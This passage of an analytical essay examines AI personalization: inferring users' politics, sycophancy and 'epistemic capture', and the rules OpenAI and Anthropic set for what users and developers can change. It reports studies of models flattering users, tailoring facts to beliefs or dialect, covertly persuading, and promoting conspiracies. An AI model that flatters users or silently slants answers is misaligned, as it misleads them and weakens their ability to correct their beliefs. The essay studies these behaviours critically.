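| The system inferred it | Nothing | The guess may be wrong, and she may think everyone gets this answer | A question before the answer |

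If a user asks for a progressive reading of rent caps, she knows it is one-sided and can ask for a conservative one next. If the system silently infers her politics and gives her the same reading, she will probably assume it gives everyone that answer. When her neighbor argues against rent caps, she may then think his view conflicts with a neutral assessment.

The old setting is harder to judge because she did consent to something. Perhaps she chose it while writing an essay on Marx and never imagined it would affect what she read before a local vote. Consent to an adaptation weakens as the topic moves away from what the person had in mind, and a setting that changed how the assistant described vaccine trials would go well beyond what she could reasonably have expected.

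### When inference is harmless

*Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "implicit personalization" for when a model infers a user's background from how she asks a question and tailors its answer to fit. If she asks "what color is a football?", the spelling suggests that she is American, so the model says brown. If she writes "colour", the model says black and white.

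Jin and colleagues would judge whether this is acceptable in a given case by asking three questions, each based on a school of moral philosophy. Does the tailored answer do more good than the general one, and for whom? Does using this information about the user break any law, such as a privacy or discrimination law? Would people accept the practice after open discussion, and have users received enough information to consent?

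The football answer does well on all three. Silently treating the user as a socialist may please her, but it leaves her less informed about the other side, and nobody has asked for her consent. The spelling helps the model work out what "football" means, but the question about rent caps was already clear, so using the union chats changes which considerations she sees. In both cases the assistant can avoid guessing, by describing both kinds of ball or giving more than one view of rent caps.

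An assistant that never inferred anything would be tiresome because users would constantly have to explain themselves. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI's Model Spec allows inference but ranks explicit instructions above implicit ones at the same level of authority. That ranking doesn't apply to the woman asking about rent caps, because she has given no explicit instruction that could conflict with the inference.

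Jin and colleagues also tested whether models make harmful inferences. In one experiment, a user stated a true or false belief, such as that the earth is flat, and then asked about something else, such as whether vaccination causes autism. GPT-4 answered correctly 89 percent of the time for users who had stated a true belief, and about 7 percentage points less often for those who had stated a false one. Five of the other seven models showed similar drops. The models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current products. But the user had expressed no view on vaccines, so the autonomy argument doesn't justify the change as giving her what she asked for.

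Another experiment compared essays that models wrote in response to prompts in standard American English, African American English and the English of second-language speakers. Jin and colleagues conclude that essay quality varied with the English of the prompt for only one model, Alpaca. By their stated significance threshold, however, it varied for six of the seven models between at least one pair of these varieties, though not always in the same direction. If a student gets a worse essay because of how she writes, no one could reasonably call that her preference.

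### Does disclosure fix a silent inference?

The obvious remedy is to tell the user, but how much this helps depends on what she learns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of nudges, which are ways of presenting options that steer people without removing any choice, separates knowing that a feature is there, knowing its purpose and knowing how it works. If the assistant says "Based on your past chats", the woman learns only that her history mattered somehow. If it says "I've argued from a socialist perspective because you've mentioned your union", she learns what it did and why. ChatGPT's "memory sources" control is closer to the first message, since a list of memories doesn't show how they changed the answer.

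The encyclopedia also suggests that a nudge limits someone's autonomy if she would reject it on learning about it, and it would then stop working. By this test, giving a user a socialist reading without telling her limits her autonomy if she would have wanted both sides, but not if she would have asked for that reading anyway. The system usually can't tell which is the case, so it should ask before adapting.

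Disclosure may also change less than people expect. The encyclopedia cites a 2014 study of end-of-life care in which a default influenced people just as much when they knew that someone had chosen it for its effectiveness. If political slant works similarly, users could read a notice about the slant and still be influenced by it. A slanted answer with a notice would then protect them less than a balanced answer with an offer of other perspectives.

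*Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* favors open choices for much the same reason, but acknowledges their drawbacks. Perhaps few users would accept an invitation to see another perspective. Side-by-side answers take longer to read, and someone has to decide which two to show. Asking users to choose a perspective before they start would be cumbersome, since most conversations aren't political, and they might later forget what they chose, which would bring back the problem with the seven-month-old setting.

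Disclosure can make a one-sided argument honest, but it does little to justify a false factual claim. If an assistant said, "I'm telling you the vaccine is dangerous because you seem to believe it," a user who understood the disclosure would have no reason to believe the claim, and a user who skipped it would still be misinformed.

### Asking not to know and asking for falsehoods

A user may knowingly give up some information. Suppose a man waiting for scan results asks the assistant not to mention survival rates. The assistant can respect this, even though it would normally include those figures if they might affect his decisions, because he knows what it is leaving out and can ask for it later. But his request doesn't permit the assistant to invent better survival rates, because he might then plan his last year around them.

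The user might still say he wants the invented figures. Lying to him wouldn't be paternalistic in the usual sense, since he has consented. But like an instruction to always agree with him, this request works only once he has forgotten it. By then it is much like a preference the assistant inferred without telling him, because he no longer knows why he is getting these answers.

Mill's view of slavery is useful here. He thought that a person may not sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up. A request such as "tell me comforting things and never admit it, even if I ask" is far less drastic, but it has a similar defect. It takes away the evidence the user would need to reconsider the request itself, whereas he can end a role-play at any time by asking a sincere question. (Someone who thinks that consent always settles the matter will reject this argument,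 and will probably reject Mill's too.)

### What users say they want

In late 2023, the researchers who collected the PRISM ratings also asked 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers to describe in a few sentences how an AI should always behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorts the answers by the values they mention. Truthfulness was the most common, at 49 percent, and no other value exceeded 23 percent.

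Only 12 percent asked for customization. Some of them just wanted a different manner for professional work than for storytelling, an example the question suggested. Others wanted an assistant fitted to them personally, including one who asked for answers that matched their religious viewpoints. About 1 percent explicitly rejected personalization, and 18 percent objected to an AI that is biased or tries to influence its users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions.

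People wrote whatever came to mind, so the half who didn't mention truth may have taken it for granted. Sorting the answers also took some judgment, and two human coders agreed only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

People who wanted the truth often meant different things by it. Some asked for expert consensus or reliable sources, and others wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves. A smaller group trusted processes such as peer review, and some wanted unpopular truths without "political correctness." *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up project, likewise uses separate categories for preferences about factual truth, not lying, admitting uncertainty and presenting multiple viewpoints.

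These people disagree mostly about how to find the truth, so an assistant can adapt to them without giving expert consensus to one user and unpopular views to another. It can cite medical bodies to a user who trusts them and go through the trial results with one who doesn't, while giving both the same conclusions with the same confidence.

Users who want the truth don't always recognize it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations from the PRISM dataset. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user chose the answer with the most mistakes. Another user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda.

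Many respondents drew their own distinction between default behavior and behavior a user requests. One wanted no abusive language "unless expressly requested," and another said the AI should never sound human unless asked to. A rating that records only which of two answers someone prefers can't capture these conditions.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts on sensitive subjects. The company compared their rankings with those of GPT-5 Thinking, which it had told to apply the Model Spec. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

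The 80 percent figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the rules, and OpenAI concedes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading. All the participants could read English, and they judged each behavior without weighing it against others. Someone who liked a politically tailored answer, for example, didn't have to consider what would happen if millions of people received one. The prompts came from hypothetical users, so the survey is better evidence of how people think an assistant should treat others than of what they want for themselves.

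*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published the reasons that the same participants gave. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides, and on average rated a one-sided stance as something to avoid. In another prompt, a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead asked how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants on average opposed helping him, even within the law, and wanted the assistant to object to the discrimination. They evidently didn't think an assistant should serve every wish its user has. These ratings correctly predicted which of two new answers a person would prefer only a little over 60 percent of the time, so individuals often differed from the group.

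People's stated priorities may not match their choices. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalyzes the PRISM data, in which participants also rated the importance of seven qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality averaged 88.7, and values came last at 54.2. When participants later explained why they had chosen particular answers, factuality fell to 79.4 and values rose to 67. They could skip qualities that didn't apply, which may account for some of the change, but values seem to matter more when people have real answers in front of them.

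Specific requests were more informative than general priorities. Participants who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. Their rankings of the seven general qualities didn't predict this. Personal data helped very little, as in Eldagla and colleagues' tests. At best, it improved predictions of which answer a participant would choose by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people like in general improved them by 1.11 points. A typical participant had only six conversations. With so little history, a developer will probably learn more about someone's preferred answer length by asking.

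## Epistemic capture: when an assistant entrenches what its user believes

Suppose a man is always tired because he has an underactive thyroid, which a blood test would reveal, but he decides that mold in his apartment is making him ill. He mentions the mold to his assistant, which stores this in memory and keeps bringing up mold when he later asks about his headaches, sleep and diet. He finds these answers perceptive, so he asks the assistant more and his doctor less. Two years later he has bought several air purifiers but still hasn't had the blood test.

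Epistemic capture is a state in which a person relies for information on a source that confirms their beliefs, so that errors no longer get corrected. An assistant that always agreed with a user would do little harm if the user ignored it, and relying on one source would be fairly safe if it contradicted the user when they were wrong. Most of a captured person's beliefs may be true, but the person has lost a way of finding out which ones are false, and with it some of their epistemic autonomy.

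### Persuasion, bubbles and echo chambers

Persuasion changes what someone believes, whereas capture keeps it the same. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. Nobody has to persuade or manipulate the tired man, since he supplied the belief himself. Persuasion could even end his capture, if his doctor talked him into the blood test.

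Capture also differs from two better-known problems, filter bubbles and echo chambers. The activist Eli Pariser popularized the term "filter bubble" in 2011 to describe search engines and social media showing people only what fits their past behavior. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), distinguishes bubbles, which leave out relevant voices, from echo chambers, which teach their members to distrust outsiders. Hearing the missing voices may be enough to help someone in a bubble, but people in an echo chamber have often heard them already and dismissed them. Outside criticism may even make them surer of their views if other members warned them to expect it.

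The tired man needn't be in either. He can read an article about thyroid disease and find it credible. But if he asks the assistant whether it applies to him, and the assistant replies that his symptoms sound more like mold, he goes on believing what he did before. A link to an opposing view might help someone in a bubble, but it would do little for him while he lets the assistant decide how that view applies to his case.

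### How capture would develop

Capture could develop through a loop of five steps, each of which can fail.

| Step | What must hold | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant adapts to his belief | It detects the belief and changes what it asserts, not only its style | The same factual claims for every user |
| He trusts it more | He takes its agreement as a sign that it is competent | He notices that it agrees with everything |
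| He relies on it more | He asks it about his health instead of asking other people | He enjoys using it but still sees his doctor |
| He meets less correction | Neither other people nor events show him that he is wrong | A blood test or a blunt sister |
| The assistant adapts further | New chats or ratings reinforce what the system has learned about him | A memory that stores his tastes but not his theories |

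Researchers have tested the initial adaptation most thoroughly. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, for example, all 14 models agreed inappropriately more often when given a user's profile, although the effect was tiny in some.

How readily people discover their mistakes depends heavily on the subject. Someone who is wrong about a bus timetable finds out when he misses the bus. A person can be wrong for years about why he is tired, or whether his sister resents him, without anything so obvious to correct him.

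Even if every step occurs, the loop needn't spiral out of control. Suppose the assistant becomes slightly more agreeable, and the other steps turn this into a further rise *g* times as large. That rise causes another, and so on. As long as *g* is below 1, the total is a fixed multiple of the original rise:

$$1 + g + g^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g}$$

Four links connect the five steps. If each link passes on half of the change, *g* is about 0.06 and the loop adds only 7 percent to the original rise. If each passes on 80 percent, *g* is 0.41 and the total is 1.7 times the original. These shares are invented, and real links wouldn't pass on a constant share. But because *g* is the product of all four, one weak link limits the loop even when the others are strong.

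Capture can also happen without a spiral. If the man relies entirely on an assistant that agrees with him, he won't discover his mistake, even if the assistant never becomes more agreeable.

### What one agreeable conversation does

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how a model's agreement affects users' trust in it and their wish to use it again. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what people had done or planned to do, and found that the models did so "49% more often than humans."

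That sounds like a relative increase, but the figure is really a gap in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39 percent of the time, and the paper's chart labels each model with its distance above that baseline. The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), which has the same title, lists the underlying counts. The models averaged 87 percent, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high. (The *Science* paper gives the gap as 48 in one place and 49 in another.)

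These rates count only replies that clearly endorsed the action or clearly didn't. Depending on the model, 57 to 86 percent of replies did neither. When all replies are counted, the preprint's figures imply that the models still explicitly endorsed the action about twice as often as people did, at about 25 percent compared with 12 percent. Two of the models, Mistral-7B and Qwen, endorsed it about as rarely as people.

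Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. About two thirds imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. The other 800 discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

On a seven-point scale, participants who got approval felt more in the right, by 1.5 to 2 points in the imagined disputes and by 1 point in their own conflicts. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise make amends, by 1 to 1.5 points in the imagined disputes and by half a point in their own conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50 percent of those who got approval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the rest.

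Approval also made people trust the model more. Ratings of its competence rose by 6 to 8 percent and ratings of its integrity by 6 to 9 percent. In both the imagined disputes and the live chats, people said they were about 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions.

Neither a friendly tone nor telling people that a reply came from an AI significantly changed how much it affected their judgment of the dispute. In one experiment, the effect was stronger among people who considered the adviser objective. In the live chats, participants mentioned objectivity or fairness about as often after talking to the approving chatbot as to the disapproving one (7 and 8 percent of written comments), so it seems that few people discounted the approval as flattery.

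The approving chatbot also asked people to consider the other person's point of view in fewer than 10 percent of its messages. If the tired man's assistant behaved similarly, it would never bring up the thyroid.

However, the experiments had no neutral condition. In the live chats, the researchers told the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." We therefore can't tell whether the approving chatbot made people surer of themselves or the disapproving one made them less sure. Part of the difference in trust may also come from people disliking an adviser that condemns them. The researchers had asked for conflicts in which either side could be right, so the disapproving chatbot was probably unfair to some participants.

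These findings support the links from agreement to trust and from trust to an intention to return. The results can't show whether people do return, or whether they stop asking anyone else.

### What happens over several days

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a study of 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had no personal information, another's had summaries of the earlier sessions, and a third's had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

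Personalization made little difference. People felt closer to the chatbot and considered it more competent as the days went by, but at about the same rate in all three groups. In a test of over-reliance, the AI suggested new uses for a household item, some of them impossible, and participants were told that a bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers. Neither personalized group accepted more of the impossible suggestions. The group whose chatbot had a memory may have accepted more of the plausible ones, but that isn't a sign of over-reliance.

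At first, both personalized groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the group without personalization. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon can feel intrusive.

Other results fit the loop better. The number of personal details people revealed grew faster when the chatbot remembered them, which would give a commercial system more to adapt to. By the end, the memory group and the group without personalization had also become less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, while the questionnaire group had not. The drop also occurred without personalization, so personalization can't be its main cause. Chatbots may not have caused it either, since the study had no group that didn't use one.

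The study also found that after the five days, participants thought it more acceptable for people to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots. After adjusting for their initial views, the two personalized groups ended up less accepting of seeking advice than the group without personalization. But the study didn't test whether people became surer of views they already held about their relationships, and it didn't vary how much the chatbot sided with users. It is therefore good evidence that a chatbot's knowledge of its user doesn't by itself create much dependence within a week. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot that also agreed with its user might have a larger effect. They cite an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. If that effect is common, people could lose touch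 with the friends who would have corrected them.

### When ratings feed back into the model

*PRISM-X* tested whether training on people's ratings produces a more agreeable model, and whether people then reward it. Researchers invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. They trained one copy of a small Llama model on everyone's ratings, and another on the same ratings with a learned component for each user. In sessions that averaged 52 minutes, participants talked to both trained models, the original, and a model given a written description of the participant, without knowing which was which.

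Participants rated the model with pooled training 4.3 points higher than the original on a 100-point scale, and the personally trained model 5.8 points higher than the original. Training also increased sycophancy by half a point on a ten-point scale, as scored by an automated grader. Each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, after adjusting for answer length and several other traits.

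Training on ratings increased sycophancy, and people rated sycophantic answers higher, as the loop requires. But half a point of extra sycophancy accounts for only about 1 point on the 100-point rating scale. The increase in sycophancy is an average over both trained models, so it doesn't show that personal training is worse than pooled training.

A similar loop appeared within conversations. After a more sycophantic reply, users tended to become slightly more flattering and agreeable, and the model's next reply then tended to be more sycophantic. These links had coefficients of 0.06 and 0.15, where 1 would mean the change carried over in full. Links this weak would add very little to the original rise in sycophancy, although a longer relationship could work differently.

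Participants found it more acceptable for an assistant to learn from their stated preferences or ratings than from information it had inferred about them (74 points versus 52). Learning from ratings gives users more control, but it is also the method that increased sycophancy here.

*PRISM-X* didn't measure changes in belief or reliance on the models. The share of its participants who used AI daily rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 32 percent in 2025, but that doesn't mean they had stopped using other sources.

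Parts of the loop occur outside experiments, though the evidence does not show that they are common. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that Anthropic analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found some in which the interaction undermined the user's ability to make decisions. Some users treated the chatbot as an authority and initially rated even problematic conversations positively.

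### Eight weeks of hidden argument

If assistants can entrench beliefs over months, they might also be able to change them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

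The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through a persuasive conversation.

This is reassuring about covert political influence, but it bears only partly on entrenchment. The chatbot argued against people's views, while an entrenching assistant would argue for them, and people usually accept weak arguments more readily when they already agree with the conclusion. The policy may also have come up rarely. Most importantly, the experiment measured changes of opinion, so it could not detect capture, which leaves a user's opinion unchanged.

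The group that had the open conversation is more informative about capture. Its members had used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, and one conversation still moved them a long way. Ordinary use had evidently not fixed their views on this policy, although they might have moved further without it.

Arguments from the lack of visible effects call for the same caution. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI now beats the best human persuaders in experiments, but finds no evidence of this outside them. A successful persuasion campaign should shift opinion, whereas the only sign of capture would be people failing to respond to good evidence, which is much harder to notice.

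Other experiments suggest that correction works when it reaches people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Both kinds of argument persuaded people. People whose model promoted the conspiracy found the model more informative and trusted AI more afterward than people whose model argued against it. Still, later corrections reversed the increase in belief, and telling the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting the conspiracy.

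In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that offered relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, lowered belief in conspiracies by about 12 points. An AI whose users knew it would try to persuade them lowered it by about 9 points, but the difference could be due to chance. An AI that had to persuade without evidence did much worse. An assistant can therefore weaken a false belief by stating the facts plainly, and many users will accept this.

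Both experiments showed people the correction, but captured people lack that exposure. A direct test of capture would give some people an agreeable assistant and others an assistant that gives everyone the same facts. After several months, researchers would offer both groups a sound correction from another source. If capture is real, people with the agreeable assistant should be less likely to read the correction or, if they do read it, to change their minds.

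### Lessons from filter bubbles

Skeptics can point out that people had similar fears about social media, and that researchers mostly found smaller effects than people had feared. A 2022 literature review for the Reuters Institute, *Echo Chambers, Filter Bubbles, and Polarisation*, found that most people have fairly varied news diets and only small minorities get all their news from partisan sources. It also found that search engines and social media generally make people's news slightly more varied, the opposite of what the filter-bubble theory predicts.

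An experiment published in 2023 by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues directly tested whether seeing like-minded content affects political attitudes. The study included more than 23,000 Facebook users, and for about three months around the 2020 US election, the researchers cut the like-minded content some of them saw by about a third. This had no measurable effect on political attitudes such as polarization or belief in false claims.

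These findings are a good reason not to assume that personalization entrenches beliefs just because it could. People who follow the news hear opposing views on television, at work and at dinner, and an assistant doesn't remove any of those sources.

But an assistant could have a stronger effect than a feed. A feed selects things that other people wrote, so their names and disagreements remain visible. An assistant combines its sources into one answer, and if the user raises an objection, it can explain the objection away. It also answers private questions, such as whether a woman was unfair to her sister, for which the user has no news coverage to compare. The disputes in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were private in this way, so evidence about political news is a poor guide to them.

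Other differences favor the assistant. A user rarely learns from a feed that he is mistaken, while an assistant can tell him so politely, in private and with evidence about his case. Someone who asks an accurate assistant about a conspiracy theory may get more correction than he would from a year of scrolling.

Consulting many sources helps only if they can disagree with the user. If the tired man asks five assistants about his symptoms, and all five have stored his theory about mold and defer to it, he learns little more from all five than he would from one. He would learn more from a doctor who has never heard the theory.

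### One error for everyone

An assistant that gives everyone the same facts avoids this kind of capture, but if it is wrong, it can mislead all its users at once.

Suppose each user is wrong about 20 of 100 questions, and different people are wrong about different ones. An assistant that agrees with everyone leaves each user with 20 errors, but on a typical question 80 percent of people still know the right answer. An assistant that gives everyone the same answers, 95 of them right, leaves users who believe it with 5 errors each. But they all have the same 5 errors, so none of them can correct the others.

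Most individuals would be better off with the uniform assistant. But a society might lose dissenters, some of whom turn out to be right. In the early 1980s, most doctors thought that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren suspected a bacterium, and in 1984 Marshall drank a culture of it and developed an inflamed stomach. A uniform assistant that confidently repeated the standard view might have discouraged younger researchers from pursuing the idea.

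An assistant that adapted to its users would have encouraged Marshall, but only because it encouraged everybody. It would also have told doctors who blamed stress that they were right, and supported many theories that led nowhere. Marshall needed an assistant that took his evidence seriously. An assistant that gave everyone the same answer could have done this by saying that the bacterial theory was unproven but worth testing.

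If an assistant gives everyone the same answer, a specialist who spots a mistake can get it corrected for everyone, as with a published article. This advantage over personalized answers would shrink if specialists learned their own subjects mainly from the same assistant, since they would share its mistakes.

The best protection against a shared error is therefore several sources that make different mistakes, such as laboratories, newspapers and assistants from competing companies. Each assistant can make the same factual claims to all its users, even if those claims differ from a competitor's. A user who notices the difference has a reason to check, whatever he believed beforehand.

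## The rules developers and governments have written

Competing assistants differ partly because their developers have given them different rules about what a user can change. OpenAI and Anthropic have published theirs at length. The US government has also written rules about political slant, mainly for the models it buys.

### OpenAI's levels of authority

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec and trains its models to follow that document. Every rule in it has a level of authority, and so does every instruction from a user or a developer (here, someone who builds a product on OpenAI's models). Higher levels override lower ones. The edition of October 27, 2025 has five levels (OpenAI, 2025).

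| Level | Who sets the rules | What can change them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing anyone writes in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI | OpenAI, for example for users of a certain age |
| Developer | Developers, with some defaults from OpenAI | An explicit instruction from the developer |
| User | Users, with some defaults from OpenAI | An explicit instruction from the user or developer |
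| Guideline | OpenAI | An explicit instruction, or a cue such as the user's history |

For personalization, the important difference is between the bottom two levels. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. If a user's past chats show that she likes short answers, the model can also keep its answers short without being asked. OpenAI puts as many rules as it can at the guideline level to avoid being paternalistic.

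The rules on objectivity, honesty and sycophancy are one level higher. (Zvi Mowshowitz found the rules on objectivity and lying at that level in the February 2025 edition too.) A user can therefore get a socialist reading of rent caps by asking for one, but the model shouldn't give her one just because she has chatted about union meetings. OpenAI's ranking in effect reflects the moral difference between acting on a user's request and acting on an inference about her.

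OpenAI has also committed that customization and personalization in ChatGPT and its other consumer products should "never override any principles above the 'guideline' level." It encourages outside developers to do the same but doesn't require it.

Read literally, this clause forbids too much. Custom instructions are a form of customization, and the objectivity rule ranks above guideline level. The assistant would therefore have to refuse a user who wrote "argue from a socialist perspective" in her settings, even though she could get the same thing by typing those words into the chat. OpenAI probably means that its own adaptations can't override these rules, while anything the user writes herself counts as an explicit instruction.

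On that reading, a setting she chose seven months ago still counts as explicit. When it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject, OpenAI tells its models to consider how much time has passed but to lean toward treating earlier context as relevant. That guidance favors keeping the old setting, even if she has forgotten it.

### "Don't change the facts"

In July 2025, OpenAI said that its controls "don't change the facts." This promise is simpler and stricter than the one in its Model Spec, where honesty and objectivity at user level are defaults that someone can switch off.

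There is little conflict when users override the default of objectivity for themselves, since someone who asks for a debate speech or a role-play knows what she is getting. But a developer's override can conflict with what a user wants. Suppose a landlords' association builds a housing-advice chatbot on one of OpenAI's models and instructs it to present only the case against rent caps. The association is allowed to override the default, and its instructions outrank the user's, so a tenant who asks for both sides may not get them.

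OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know a developer's instructions exist and may have different goals from the developer. The tenant is no better off than if the system had silently guessed her politics, because she never asked for a one-sided answer and can't tell that she is getting one, even if every sentence in it is true.

OpenAI expects competition to limit this, because developers who impose overly restrictive rules should lose users. But a tenant who doesn't notice the slant has no reason to leave. She can also turn to ChatGPT, where OpenAI's commitments are stricter. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to never using system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT.

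OpenAI also forbids using its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. That would cover some one-sided chatbots, though people will disagree about which. So the July statement fairly summarizes what OpenAI promises for ChatGPT, but it doesn't hold for everything that runs on OpenAI's models.

### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI published a new edition of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the red lines, which include the clause on personalization, did not change, and the levels of authority barely changed.

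Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules so that style could depend more on users' preferences. The company reasons that good style varies with language, culture and the individual, and that a user's feedback and context are evidence of what she likes. The rules on perspective remain stricter. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one based on a guess about what they want to hear.

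What counts as style is disputed here too. The material OpenAI retired as style guidance included instructions to love humanity and be curious, and thezvi objects that these were never matters of style. He has a point if a model that cared less about people would give different advice, not just the same advice in a cooler tone.

*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that a new section of OpenAI's Model Spec, "consider context carefully," covers how models should use memories and earlier conversations. In one example, a user who once said "I'm a committed Democrat" asks about a Supreme Court decision that limits deference to government agencies. The model should explain the decision and give supporters' and critics' views. It should not open by complaining that the conservative majority has made it harder for agencies to do their jobs.

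When advising on job offers, however, the model may use priorities the user has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it shows her those assumptions and lets her correct them. OpenAI permits advice based on remembered values but not news coverage slanted to match a remembered political party. This is close to the distinction between advising someone according to her values and agreeing with her.

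Remembered facts about the user raise a different concern, privacy. In another example, a user asks the model to order pad thai, and an old restaurant order in the model's context mentions his severe peanut allergy. The model should mention the allergy and ask whether to add a note. Ignoring the allergy would be a mistake, and so would adding the note without asking, because he never told the model about the allergy himself.

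OpenAI also decided what the model should do when a user's new instruction conflicts with an earlier one. If a man has told the model not to let him order sweets on impulse and then asks for a lava cake, the model should check with him first. If he confirms that he wants to drop the earlier instruction, it should order the cake. thezvi would let people bind themselves more firmly. But OpenAI's rule has an advantage when the instruction concerns beliefs, because a user who told the assistant always to agree with him can cancel that instruction at any time.

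His main criticism is that many of the new examples are too easy to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The Democrat example is arguably too easy, since naming a party plainly isn't a request for slanted news. A harder case would be a user who has explicitly asked for a progressive reading of five economic questions in a row and then asks a sixth without mentioning perspective. Her history is good evidence of what she wants, but she hasn't asked for it this time. A balanced answer that offers a progressive reading would follow the rule with little inconvenience to her.

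### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment and character and less on ranked rules. Under it, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it talks to, including through white lies or misleading selections of true statements. The constitution doesn't formally list dishonesty among its absolute prohibitions, but Anthropic wants the honesty standard to work almost like one. The standard doesn't cover performative assertions, such as those in a persuasive essay a user requested.

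The defaults that Anthropic lets users change in Claude mostly concern style. Users can ask for crude language or harsh feedback. They can also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, as long as there is no sign of risk.

Developers, whom Anthropic calls operators, can change more. They can give Claude a persona, restrict it to certain topics, or widen or narrow what users may adjust. But they can't have it give users false information that could deceive them, such as a claim that the measles vaccine is unsafe. OpenAI's Model Spec instead makes honesty a default that developers can override, although its rules against causing harm would probably still block the vaccine claim.

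On contested political questions, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people on all sides. By default, Claude should give balanced information, avoid loaded words and generally not volunteer its own opinion. If asked directly, it can decline to give its view while admitting that it has one. This restraint applies to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even to users who won't like it.

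Operators can adjust these political defaults too, so the landlords' association could probably build a one-sided chatbot on Claude. It is unclear how one-sided the chatbot could be, because leaving out too much of the case for rent caps would amount to deceiving the tenant.

The constitution has no counterpart to OpenAI's distinction between user-level rules and guidelines. It leaves Claude to judge, based on honesty and even-handedness, whether a remark in an old chat may affect a political answer. That judgment may work better than a ranking in unusual cases, but relying on it makes violations harder for outsiders to identify.

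### Who sets the bounds

Other developers have published less. A Google spokeswoman told *The Washington Post* that the company designs Gemini to give balanced responses that favor no political ideology, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. xAI has published system prompts for Grok, which show its instructions to the model but not what users may change. In July 2025, one of them included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. xAI removed the line after Grok posted antisemitic messages.

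These documents leave more to the companies than the three tiers that Kirk and colleagues proposed, which put public authorities above the company and the company above users. OpenAI's levels look similar, but OpenAI writes the top (root) level and puts developers above users. People who dislike a root-level rule can send OpenAI feedback or use another assistant, but they can't vote against the people who wrote it, as they could with a rule made by a legislature.

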